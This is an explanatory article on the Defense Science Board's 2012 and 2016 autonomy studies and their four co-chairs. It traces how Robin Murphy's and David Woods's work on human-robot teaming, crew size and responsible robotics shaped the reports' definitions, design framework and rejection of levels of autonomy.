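# The co-chairs of the Defense Science Board's autonomy studies and their published views

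## The two studies and the four people who led them

The Defense Science Board was a committee of outside experts that gave the US Secretary of Defense independent advice on science and technology from 1956 until 2026. It published two studies of autonomy, the capacity of a machine to carry out delegated functions or decisions within set limits. Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and James Shields, the head of an engineering laboratory, led the first, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Ruth David, a former science chief at the CIA, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general, led the second, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Some ideas in the two reports resemble things the chairs had written or worked on. It is harder to establish how much the chairs themselves contributed, because a group produces each Board report on instructions from the Pentagon.

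### How a study ran

The Board first met in September 1956. The Hoover Commission, which reviewed the federal government's organization, had called for a standing committee of scientists to watch for knowledge that might lead to new kinds of weapons. By 2016 the Board had places for 48 members, plus seven for the chairs of other advisory committees. Members worked mostly through task forces, which also included other experts and studied questions the Pentagon had formally put to the Board. According to the Defense Science Board's history of its first sixty years, a task force typically produced briefings and a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out. The Pentagon did not have to follow the recommendations. Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told Aerospace America that this Board and the younger Defense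 Innovation Board "merely give advice".

Each study began with terms of reference, a memo in which a senior official set the questions. The under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics issued the memo for the 2012 study on 29 March 2010, and in it he named Murphy and Shields as co-chairs. He thought that "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" might now be possible in military systems, and he asked for an account of missed opportunities, more aggressive uses, special testing needs, and barriers, including "failures of imagination."

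The task force heard 24 briefings from the military services, research agencies and six companies, and finished gathering information in October 2011. Murphy and Shields endorsed every recommendation in a memo on the findings, which they signed on 11 June 2012, and the Board sent the final report to the under secretary on 19 July. The memo is one of the few places where the co-chairs write under their own names, though most of its sentences start from what "the Task Force" concluded. Another is *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), the slide deck they used to present the results in June 2012.

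Frank Kendall, by then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, ordered the larger 2016 study in a memo that Inside Defense, a trade news service, dates to 17 November 2014. Tucker (2014) reported in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* that Kendall wanted to know which activities machines could not yet perform autonomously, when a person had to intervene, and how the Pentagon might expand its use of autonomy over the next two decades. An official close to the effort told Tucker that the department wanted "a real roadmap for autonomy".

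Twenty-five people briefed the group in six monthly sessions between February and July 2015, including Kendall, the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, and speakers from IBM, Rolls-Royce's marine business and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The group then met in closed session in Irvine, California, from 17 to 28 August, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015). It stopped gathering information that month. David and Nielsen signed their memo on 9 June 2016, and the next day the Board's chairman, Craig Fields, endorsed all the recommendations and forwarded the report. (The official notice calls it the 2015 summer study and the co-chairs' memo calls it the 2014 one, but they refer to the same study.) Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, called the report "long-awaited".

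The Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter*, filed in May 2022, barred task forces from making recommendations on the Board's behalf. A task force had to bring its advice to the full Board, which deliberated on it before anything went to the Pentagon. Both autonomy studies predate the 2022 charter, but in both of them the Board's endorsement came after the co-chairs' memo.

### Who took part

The 2012 task force had 12 members, counting Murphy and Shields. Eight of the 12 are not on the Board's list of all its members from 1956 to 2016. They were outside experts, including David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people work with automation, and Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas.

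The 2016 study lists 57 members besides its chairs. According to the Board's history, the Board had 48 sitting members at about that time, and 41 of them took part, including David and Nielsen. Fields, who forwarded the report, was one of the 57. Other things being equal, a chair can influence a group of 12 more than a group of 59.

Five of the 12 members of the 2012 task force also served on the 2016 study. They were Murphy and Shields; Brent Appleby, who was at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, during the first study and at Draper Laboratory by the second; Adele Howe, a computer scientist at Colorado State University; and James McCarthy, a retired Air Force general. Others also contributed to both studies. Anita Jones of the University of Virginia was a senior adviser to the 2012 task force and a full member in 2016. Greg Zacharias briefed the 2012 group and joined the later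 one, and Gill Pratt of DARPA briefed both. Where the reports agree, the agreement therefore comes partly from the same people and not from two independent groups.

### The four co-chairs

Robin Murphy trained as a roboticist at Georgia Tech and turned to rescue work in 1995, after watching news reports of the Oklahoma City bombing and the Kobe earthquake. She told Texas A&M University (2010) that the choice was "strictly an emotional response". At the time of the first study she was Raytheon Professor of computer science at Texas A&M and directed its Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue. DARPA's speaker biography, *Dr. Robin Murphy*, credits her with taking robots to more than 30 disasters in five countries, including the World Trade Center site and Fukushima. It also says she has served on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and the Defense Science Board. She is the only one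 of the four whose own research was about how people and robots work together. She still held the Raytheon chair in October 2022, according to Texas A&M University's *Murphy receives international award for robotics research* (2022), but ScholarLink's online profile, *Dr. Robin Murphy*, now lists her as professor emeritus.

James Shields was president and chief executive of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Draper became known for its work in guidance and navigation, including the Apollo guidance system, and later built planning software for unmanned vehicles. Shields's background was therefore in making and running such systems, while Murphy's was in studying the people around them. By 2016 he had left Draper and was a private consultant, but he still sat on the Board.

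As the CIA's deputy director for science and technology in the 1990s, Ruth David was in charge of the agency's technical research and collection systems. She then ran Analytic Services, a nonprofit that does research and analysis for the government. By the time of the 2016 report, she too was a private consultant. The 2016 study put software that plans, advises or sifts data without moving anything in the physical world in a separate category. Such software is relevant to intelligence agencies, which have long had more data than people to read it, but nothing in the report links the choice of category to David.

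Paul Nielsen retired from the Air Force as a major general, having commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory, which runs the service's science and technology programs. He then joined the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University that works on software reliability and security. He was there when he co-chaired the 2016 study. He came to autonomy through research management and software, and has no body of robotics papers comparable to Murphy's.

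On 29 January 2026, the Department of War announced that it was merging the Defense Science Board, which all four had served, with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (*War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). None of the four is among the 33 members the department named to the new board that May.

### Two definitions of autonomy

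The 2012 task force defined autonomy as a capability, or a set of capabilities, that lets a particular action of a system be "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". The term applies to an action rather than a whole vehicle. The task force kept the definition modest because its members thought that some military leaders pictured computers making independent decisions and acting without control, and that this picture was slowing adoption. They added that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. Murphy and Shields made the same correction on their slides, describing autonomy as a capability rather than a "black box".

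Under the 2016 definition, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorized entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. For the study's purposes, that entity is a software algorithm. Unlike the 2012 task force, the study group distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow prescriptive rules with no room for deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to pursue its goals, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation.

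The 2012 and 2016 definitions classify a drone that flies fixed waypoints differently. An operator enters a list of coordinates before take-off, and the autopilot steers to each point in order. Under the 2012 definition this is autonomy, since the steering is automatic and stays within programmed bounds, and the task force listed waypoint navigation among the "existing, proven autonomous capabilities" that the Pentagon was not using enough. Under the 2016 definition the same drone is only automated, because it doesn't compose its own route or choose between alternatives.

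If the drone instead detects a storm over the third waypoint, works out several ways around it, and picks one that leaves enough fuel to get home, it is autonomous under either definition. A drone that turns for home whenever it loses its radio link is more like the first case. The 2012 task force counted this as an autonomous capability too, but the 2016 test excludes it if the response is a fixed rule with no alternatives.

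The 2012 complaint about underused autonomy was therefore partly about underused automation, by the 2016 study's definitions, and a count of "autonomous" systems based on one report cannot usefully be compared with a count based on the other. The 2016 group did not strictly follow its own distinction between autonomy and automation. Its table of capabilities for autonomous systems lists "task-specific, rule-based decision" among those already available. Its members also conceded that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so they sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities, which is close to the language of 2012.

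### Evidence of a chair's influence

The bibliography of the Defense Science Board's 2012 report includes at least three works that Murphy wrote or co-wrote, one of them with Woods, her fellow member. Woods's name is on more than a dozen entries. A chair's paper in the references is strong evidence that the group had that work in front of it, but the citation cannot show who proposed it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

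A named system from a chair's institution is weaker evidence of that chair's influence. The glossary of the 2012 report includes ADEPT, planning software from Draper, and Shields could obviously have introduced it. But Draper was a large supplier of such technology, so any survey of the field might have found it. The same caution applies to Nielsen. Three of the 26 recommendations in the Defense Science Board's 2016 report assign work to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which he once commanded, while nine assign work to DARPA.

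A similar idea with no citation is the weakest evidence, because it may have come from the chair, another member, a briefer, or the terms of reference. Both under secretaries asked how the Pentagon could use more autonomy, so a recommendation to use more of it is very little evidence of the chairs' own views. The distinction between automated and autonomous systems shows the risk of crediting ideas to David or Nielsen too readily. The sentence that sets the test for an autonomous system cites a March 2015 presentation by L. G. Shattuck, who was neither a chair nor a member of the study.

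## Murphy on robots, people and responsibility

Murphy's influence is easier to trace than David's or Nielsen's. The 2012 report cites her work in the footnotes to its section on human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate, divide work and act as a team. Other parts of the section resemble her writing but have no citation.

### From rescue work to human-robot interaction

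Murphy took up the subject because of what she saw at disaster sites. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the blog of CRASAR, her rescue-robot center, she wrote that rescue robots moved, communicated and sensed badly, but that the "limiting factor" was the mismatch between the robots and what a person could take in and work out in those surroundings. She saw a deeper problem in "pervasively wrong assumptions about how people interact with robots", and did not think better screens and controls alone would fix the mismatch.

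In 2001 Murphy co-chaired a study of human–robot interaction. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human–Robot Interaction*, Jean Scholtz of DARPA and Vladimir Lumelsky of the National Science Foundation commissioned it. At the end of September, 56 people met for a day and a half at California Polytechnic State University, and nine more joined by video from Washington. The organizers mixed roboticists with psychologists, cognitive scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction.

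Burke, Murphy and colleagues published the results in 2004 in *Final Report for the DARPA/NSF Interdisciplinary Study on Human–Robot Interaction*. They concluded that engineers had focused on the robot in their designs and neglected the team. Some systems needed two operators for each robot. The disciplines also differed so much in vocabulary and method that they were unlikely to work together without sustained funding. Search and rescue was one of five fields the participants proposed for testing new ideas. It is a hard test because a rescuer might use the robot only three or four times in a 12-hour shift, for less than ten minutes each time, with little training and perhaps some resistance to having a robot there.

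Burke and colleagues sorted the open problems into six areas: communication, modeling, teamwork, usability and safety standards, fields of application, and types of user. The Defense Science Board task force listed the same six areas in the same order and cited their 2004 paper, but left "safety" out of the fourth. It clearly took the list from the paper, though not necessarily through Murphy. The list came out of a 65-person workshop, and David Woods, who also served on the task force, had been on the workshop's steering committee.

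The task force also repeated the request for money. Its members thought that assistive and entertainment robots were getting most of the field's attention, and that research on unmanned systems (vehicles or robots with no person aboard) would need separate funding. Murphy and Woods both worked in the field that stood to receive the money.

### Remote presence and taskable agents

The task force described two ways of working with a robot. In remote presence, a person sees and acts at a distance through a robot in real time. For example, a firefighter might watch live video from a drone and redirect it around a damaged building. A taskable agent carries out a whole mission while the person does something else. For example, a drone might leave to photograph a coastline and return two days later with the images. The person still has to delegate the job correctly, check that the robot has been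 given the full intent of the mission, and interpret what it brings back.

Members of the task force wrote that people want to stay involved in a robot's work partly because computer vision is limited, but also for the chance to see "the unmodeled or the unexpected". A program built to find survivors may miss a fresh crack in the wall beside them, but an engineer watching the video may notice it. The task force disagreed with the many engineers who regard remote presence as a stopgap, needed only until robots can steer themselves.

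Autonomy still has many uses in such a team. With guarded motion, for example, a person drives the robot, but the software blocks any move that would cause a collision. Other software can follow a route or draw the person's attention to part of the picture. These functions leave the person freer to look. The task force had seen signs that people in the military thought of unmanned systems as either fully autonomous or totally remote-controlled, and it called this a "false dichotomy".

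Murphy and Burke had already taken this approach in *From remote tool to shared roles* (2008). They started with remotely controlled robots and built a model of the whole team to project how the work would change as autonomy and communications improved. The task force gave no source for its two styles of teamwork. Murphy is the most likely source, because she co-chaired the task force and had been writing about remote presence for years, but the similarity to her work does not prove it.

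The unexpected is a weaker argument for remote presence than it was in 2012, because machines now recognize far more of what they see. But some missions would need remote presence however good computer vision became, because their purpose is to let a person look and decide while events are still going on, and even an excellent report from a returning robot would come too late for that.

### How many people a drone needs

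Murphy studied crew size in the field before she wrote about it in general terms. In *Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments* (2008), Murphy, Pratt and Burke analyzed 38 flights by small remote-controlled helicopters that inspected buildings after Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma. They found that each crew needed a pilot, a mission specialist to handle the camera, and a flight director to run the operation. They doubted that autonomy would shrink the crew much, because the crew also had to keep bystanders and other aircraft safe. They thought autonomy was more likely to allow more flights per mission and reduce the training a pilot needs.

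That crew has one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one for the whole operation, so a drone with one camera needs three people. By the same formula, two such drones would need five people (2 + 2 + 1), or 2.5 per drone. Adding more drones would never bring the number below two per drone. The Defense Science Board task force also reported a minimum of two people for most unmanned systems, one to operate the vehicle and another to watch the incoming data or protect the operator. The hurricane study covered crews of three, however, so it is not evidence of how larger teams would work.

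In *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), which Murphy supervised, Peschel looked more closely at the person who handles the camera. He ran 52 trials at a staged train derailment with 26 emergency responders who had never worked with small drones. The responders sometimes watched the pilot's video and told the pilot what they wanted to see, and sometimes controlled the camera themselves from an iPad.

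In an early round of trials, the responders felt more confident when they only watched and gave directions. Peschel then improved the display and let them talk freely with the pilot while they controlled the camera, and most preferred having control. He also concluded that the team needed a separate pilot whether the responders controlled the camera or only gave directions. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of trials suggests, because he compared interfaces, not crews with and without a pilot.

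### The air traffic control fallacy

Murphy and Jennifer Burke addressed the general question in "The Safe Human-Robot Ratio", a chapter in a book on military robots edited by Barnes and Jentsch (2010). According to *Gnirut* (2018), a later paper on the prospects for a fully autonomous world, they objected that researchers had often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was better in itself. Murphy and Burke wanted the ratio that best protected the team, bystanders and the robots while keeping the work efficient. To decide which jobs one person could safely combine or a machine could take over, they looked at what each team member has to watch.

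The Defense Science Board task force cited the chapter when it rejected a popular argument for small crews, which it called the "Air Traffic Control Metaphor Fallacy". According to this argument, one person should be able to supervise many drones once they can mostly fly themselves, because an air traffic controller safely handles many aircraft at once.

The comparison fails when something goes wrong. If an airliner loses an engine, the controller can clear the airspace around it, but the pilot on board flies the aircraft and deals with the fault. If one of four drones loses an engine, there is no pilot on board, so the supervisor has to notice the problem, turn away from the other three, work out what state the drone is in and start flying it. The supervisor also has to switch from watching dots on a map to using a cockpit view. The task force's account of this switch closely follows Murphy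 and Burke's approach, since it focuses on what the person has to look at.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of suddenly taking over a task from a machine. Murphy did not discover it. Engineers had met it with automation long before drones, and the task force cited a 1997 paper by David Kaber and Mica Endsley. But Burke and colleagues had already applied the idea to groups of robots in 2004, warning that an alarm from a fleet might surprise its supervisor and lead to a late or mistaken response.

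In a DARPA program on unmanned combat aircraft, however, one operator had controlled four vehicles. The task force accepted the result but pointed out that it applied to normal conditions, and that such programs had not explored serious failures or sudden changes in the situation. By 2018, according to *Gnirut*, advances in autonomy had brought a ratio of one person to five robots within reach for all kinds of tasks, without loss of safety.

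If a drone in trouble can land or return home without help, its supervisor does not have to become a pilot, and the comparison with air traffic control is more reasonable. The objection applies to failures the drone cannot handle alone, especially those that affect several drones at once, such as jamming or a storm. A demonstration in good conditions cannot show how common such failures are.

### Responsibility for what a robot does

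In 2009 Murphy and Woods published an essay proposing alternatives to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Murphy was tired of hearing engineers treat a literary device as a standard. In her CRASAR post she recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the first law because it avoided people, when the robot was avoiding sources of heat, "and people happen to be warm."

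Murphy and Woods replaced Asimov's first law with a rule that no one may deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working as a system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They reasoned that robots are legally products, so the owner or manufacturer is liable when one does harm. They were also unhappy with the safety habits of their own profession. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the permits it needed, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry black-box recorders and operators to have safety plans and checklists in writing.

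Murphy argued that a robot should respond to people according to their roles rather than obey everyone. One reason was that robots understood language poorly, which is much less true today. The other reason, which has held up better, was that not everyone who gives a robot an order has the authority to do so. A robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. It should also take account of people who give it no orders, such as a patient it passes in a hospital corridor.

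Their last law gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and respects the other two laws. A remote operator works with delays and a limited view, and may be tired or distracted. Murphy and Woods compared the usual reliance on such an operator to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. But a robot that protects itself must also give way when a person needs it to. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods said a robot should refuse to drive off a ledge, "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge."

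No one could program the laws into a robot. Murphy explained in the CRASAR post that she had insisted on three laws, matching Asimov's, to make a point. She agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over.

The essay is based on a distinction between functional morality, which assumes that a robot understands enough to make moral decisions itself, and operational morality, the professional responsibility of those who design, deploy and handle robots. The Defense Science Board task force used both terms, and its members complained that many companies and program managers seemed to treat autonomy as exempt from operational responsibility. Citing the essay and closely following Murphy and Woods's argument and wording, they added that unpredictable behavior does not excuse designers, who should expect surprises and build systems that can cope with them.

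Murphy and Woods also complained in the essay that robots still could not be relied on to return home when they lost their radio signal. In 2012 the task force included automatic return in its list of underused capabilities, without a citation. Many engineers would have agreed with the complaint, so this is weaker evidence of Murphy's influence than the passage on operational morality.

### The case for ethics inside the robot

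Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took a different approach in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check planned uses of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that violated them. He argued that robots might eventually follow those laws more reliably than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself.

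The Defense Science Board task force cited Arkin's book as an example of the attention that robot ethics had received. Its members found the debate "theoretically interesting" but harmful. They thought it increased distrust by encouraging people to imagine robots with far more initiative than real robots had, and distracted designers from writing suitable rules of engagement and taking responsibility for their systems.

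This does not quite answer Arkin. A governor that applies rules written by people is also engineered, and its designers could be as accountable for it as for the brakes. Murphy and Woods's better objection was that robots could not reliably recognize people or judge their intentions. Even if its rules are correct, a governor that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will misapply them. But this objection weakens as robots get better at perception, while the case for holding designers responsible does not.

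In 2016 *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, the magazine that had published the essay, ran a response to it. According to the summary in IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), both Asimov's laws and the Murphy-Woods alternatives assume that a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on people and machines together. This criticism fits the first alternative law poorly, because that law gives the duty to people and treats them and the robot as one system. It is stronger against the second, because a robot that responds to people according to their roles has to work out who they are and what they are entitled to ask. Murphy and Woods had partly recognized this, and called it ironic that meeting their human-centered laws would require more capable robots.

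### Drones at the Surfside collapse

Murphy returned to the 2012 report in a briefing to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She gave it some time after June 2021, when Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed. Murphy, in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, presented the task force's slides again and then used the response at Surfside to illustrate them. (HADR stands for humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.)

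Squads from fire, police and other agencies flew drones around the clock, making about 600 flights. They used the drones to give rescuers a live view, map the site, examine the structure and inform the public. Only the mapping drones flew autonomously, and people still had to process their images by hand. Murphy classed the other three uses as remote presence. She wrote that flying was "the easy part" and that the hard part was processing the data quickly enough to share it.

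The squads, which chose their own equipment, had also chosen not to use an American drone with the most advanced autonomous obstacle avoidance. They most often flew a Chinese model, the DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Duo. Murphy explained that they wanted reliable drones that were easy to carry and recharge, cheap enough to lose, and usable indoors and outdoors, day and night. In her view, the American drone optimized one capability "but not the system".

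The Surfside evidence comes from a single disaster, as interpreted by Murphy herself. It does show that experienced crews preferred remote presence for most purposes when more autonomous drones were available, as she and the task force would have predicted. It is less clear that they would make the same choice if the autonomous drones were also cheaper and more convenient.

She ended with a slide headed "My Personal Assessment", one of the few places where she separated her own opinion from the task force's. She wrote that AI offers capabilities of its own and supports those of people but "does not replace humans", and that its capabilities have to fit the larger system. She called the design framework from the 2012 report a good start.

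## Why the 2012 report rejected levels of autonomy

The 2012 task force advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, the scales that rank a system from full human control to full machine control. Its members had seen the military services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money on defining autonomy. They offered a design framework instead, as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

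### Where the levels came from

The best-known scale dates from the 1970s, when MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of sharing a decision between a person and a computer. At the first level, the computer gives no help. At the fifth, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at the tenth, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

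The task force did not object to Sheridan's scale as a description. It explained in its 2012 report that Sheridan had wanted terms for what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment in a mission. Planners who later used the scale assumed that a whole vehicle operated at one level and that each level was harder to build than the one below. On those assumptions, a service could plan its progress by aiming for, say, level four in one decade and level eight in the next.

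### Problems with a ladder

An armed surveillance drone shows why a whole vehicle rarely has a single level of autonomy. Its software may steer along a route without human input, which puts steering near the top of the scale. It may also suggest which truck to follow but let the operator choose, which puts tracking around the middle. Only a person decides whether to fire. In bad weather, the operator may take over the steering while the software continues to monitor the engine. The task force argued that a mission consists of many such functions, often running at the same time, and that the division of work in each can change during the mission.

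The task force also thought that the levels drew attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. If a program's next milestone is a more sophisticated function, its engineers have little reason to work on the displays that let an operator check what the drone is doing. The task force blamed this focus on the computer for brittle designs, which tend to fail in conditions the engineers didn't plan for. The services then had to add people to handle what the designs could not.

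The top of the scale caused a different problem, because it suggested that the goal was an unsupervised machine. Task force members thought this encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders. They said that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is.

The drone example shows that a single level of autonomy can't describe a whole vehicle, but each function could still have its own level. The task force came close to admitting this. Its members described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision, and in their advice on testing they discussed what had to change "as the level of autonomy increases". People evidently need a way to say that a machine is doing more of a job than before.

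### Who uses a function, and when

In the framework's first view, designers ask who in the chain of command would use a function. Pilots and sensor operators control the vehicle and its cameras. Team leaders plan missions and coordinate several vehicles. Mission commanders and their staff assess the whole situation and prepare for contingencies.

The task force found most existing autonomy at the bottom of this chain, in jobs such as turning waypoints into a flight path. At the top, staff often still worked largely by hand to match dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. Planning software is well suited to that job, but a roadmap based on how independently a vehicle flies would leave it out.

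The second view divides a mission into a beginning, a middle and an end. Before take-off, software can plan the route and some alternatives. During the flight it can navigate and detect signs that the plan no longer fits, and at the end it can land the drone and start sorting the data. Most of the effort had gone into navigation during the middle of missions that were going to plan.

A designer can combine the two views in a grid, with the roles down one side and the mission phases along the top. For each cell, the designer then decides what the person does and what the computer does.

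### The five trade-offs

The third view covers five trade-offs in designing a system. Autonomy can expand what the system is able to do, but the task force compared it to a balloon that can pop if designers ignore these trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against the ability to adapt to surprises | The system becomes brittle |
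| Plans | Efficiency in following a plan against thoroughness in checking that it still fits | The system sticks to the wrong plan or struggles to revise it |
| Impact | Concentrating decisions and action in one unit against spreading them over several | Coordination costs too much |
| Perspectives | A close view of one place against a wide view of the whole area | People have too much data and decide slowly |
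| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term goals | People and machines stop working together well |

The report's bullet list of the five swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives. The definitions above follow the report's table and longer explanations, which agree with each other.

A route planner shows how the first two trade-offs work. If it always picks the route that uses the least fuel, it may leave no reserve for a detour, which is a loss of fitness. If it also saves computing time by reusing last week's map, it may keep sending trucks to a bridge that has since collapsed.

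Responsibility is the least obvious of the five. The task force wanted the machine to do enough of the immediate work that people could concentrate on the aims of the whole mission. Its members warned that if designers get this wrong, units may shift risk or blame to one another, and investigators may attribute a system's failures to "human error".

The framework includes questions to consider but no quantities. The task force called for a formal measure of brittleness but did not have one. A program manager could learn from the table that a more efficient planner might make a system less resilient, but not by how much.

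### The Predator example

The task force illustrated the trade-offs with military drones, mainly the Predator, which the Air Force used for surveillance and strikes. Planners first expected to maintain 20 orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets. (An orbit, or combat air patrol, is 24 hours of coverage.) Demand then rose to 85 orbits, seven days a week, with the drones' sensors covering whole areas.

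This was more than the designers had planned for, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol. At that rate, all 85 patrols would have needed 14,450 people. The Air Force was flying about 57 and hoped to reach 65 by 2013. The task force treated the episode as a failure of fitness, because commanders had pushed a new capability to its limits and left little slack for surprises.

The task force reported that the extra data from the Predator had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It expected new cameras that filmed much wider areas to raise the number of analysts needed for each orbit from 19 to as many as 2,000.

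The figure under responsibility is harder to interpret. Members of the task force wrote that "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" if the drone handled take-off and landing itself. They may have meant that automation would cut the total operating cost by 30%, or that take-off and landing made up 30% of the cost and automation would save some or all of that share. The task force gave no calculation to show which it meant.

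The example also fits the framework less neatly than the task force implied. The trade-offs are supposed to help designers foresee harm from added autonomy, but these drones had little autonomy. The task force itself said that they had started as remotely operated prototypes and that their designers had hardly considered which jobs the computer could take over. Much of the staffing therefore came from rising demand and too little automation. The figures are good evidence that stretching a design beyond its purpose is expensive, but they only weakly support blaming levels of autonomy.

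### Woods's part and Murphy's

The trade-offs probably came from David Woods, the Ohio State researcher on the task force. *Beyond Simon's Slice* (2011), which he wrote with Hoffman, sets out five fundamental trade-offs that limit the performance of systems in which people and intelligent machines depend on one another. The task force listed the essay in its bibliography but did not cite it in the footnotes to its discussion of the trade-offs.

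Traces of an earlier vocabulary also remain. A diagram in Murphy's later slides uses "ecology", "cognizance", "effectivity" and "perspicuity" in place of fitness, plans, impact and perspectives, and "perspicuity" appears once in the report's discussion of perspectives. Someone evidently replaced technical terms with plainer ones, and may have swapped the two descriptions in the bullet list while doing so.

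Robin Murphy's contribution is clearest in the report's discussion of responsibility, where the task force wrote that designers should follow "new laws of responsible robotics" and cited the essay she had written with Woods. The complaint that levels neglect people also fits what she had learned from rescue work, and she still called the framework a good start years later. But Woods had long made similar arguments about automation, so it is unclear from the resemblance which of them persuaded the others.

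One passage is hard to reconcile with Murphy's research on crews. The task force claimed that existing software could replace the two people who run a soldier's small drone with one part-time operator running several drones. This claim also seems inconsistent with the minimum crew of two given elsewhere in the report. A committee can leave such differences unresolved, so not every page necessarily reflects its chairs' opinions.

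### Buying software separately from vehicles

The task force wanted the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicles that use it. This follows from treating autonomy as a set of software functions instead of a level assigned to a vehicle. A service that thinks in levels will tend to buy a new vehicle when it wants more autonomy, even though it could update the software on the one it has.

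Contractors owned the software in most of the unmanned systems then in use, so the Pentagon had to go back to the same company for every improvement. The task force proposed that the government own the software and publish its interfaces, so that any contractor, laboratory or agency could modify it. It recommended that each service start at least one such project, preferably for an existing vehicle. If a service still bought the software and the vehicle together, the task force wanted it to at least obtain the source code.

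Buying software separately from the vehicle also carries a risk, because software that recognizes trucks from the air depends on the aircraft's camera and processor. The task force itself had complained that the Pentagon bought aircraft and sensors separately from the systems that process their data, and had called for closer integration. Published interfaces help only if the vehicle's designers leave room for future software.

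The report gives little evidence that the advice came from James Shields, who had run Draper, a laboratory that made this kind of software. The task force named two Draper products, ADEPT and Maritime Open Architecture Autonomy (MOAA), as examples of software in which a central planner directs a team of vehicles, but it named software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the same sentence. It had just explained that researchers generally avoid central control because the whole team then depends on one controller. Neither Draper product is in the report's table of open software projects.

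Shields's career was mainly in management. *James D. Shields*, a profile published by Riverside Research, the nonprofit whose board he chairs, describes his 29 years at the technology company TASC and 13 at Draper, where he extended the laboratory's work into biomedical, energy and intelligence systems. He was Draper's vice president for programs when the laboratory chose him as president, according to MIT News' *Draper selects new president* (2006). In a Draper news release about board appointments, he said the new directors would help the laboratory "develop new initiatives in support of national interests".

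None of these includes his opinion on levels of autonomy or on who should own software. His joint memo with Murphy does not show which of them, if either, had argued for dropping levels or for buying software separately.

### How the press and the Pentagon responded

Early coverage focused on the report's call for more autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), reassured readers that the Board was not asking for Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and quoted the Board's warnings about brittle designs.

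Goldsmith's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (2012) reproduced part of a story by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who was surprised that distrust and misunderstanding were holding military robots back. Ackerman quoted the task force's line about "us versus the computer". The task force was criticizing the levels of autonomy in that passage, but neither Goldsmith nor the federation mentioned them.

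Pentagon researchers paid more attention to the framework. Jon Bornstein led a group that coordinated autonomy research across the department. His 2015 briefing to industry, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, began with the 2012 report's definition of autonomy, its three views and its advice to separate software from vehicles. The department had requested $149 million for autonomy research that year, and Bornstein sorted the work by technical problem, such as machine perception or testing, instead of by level of autonomy.

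He still used the word "level," however. He wanted people and machines to be able to adjust "the level of authority and decision-making" to suit the mission and how well each was performing. He meant a setting that could change during a mission, which is much closer to Sheridan's original idea than to a ladder.

### The defense of levels

Some researchers had always used levels in this more flexible way. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley examined levels between manual control and full automation as a way to keep operators involved. The task force cited their paper for the out-of-the-loop problem but did not discuss this use of levels.

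Mica Endsley has since answered the objection that a vehicle has no single level of autonomy. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she proposed that designers choose a level for each function, such as guidance or targeting, and decide when it should apply. This is nearly the same as filling in the task force's grid of roles and phases. She also shared the task force's worry that people lose track of what a machine is doing. She described an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when it fails.

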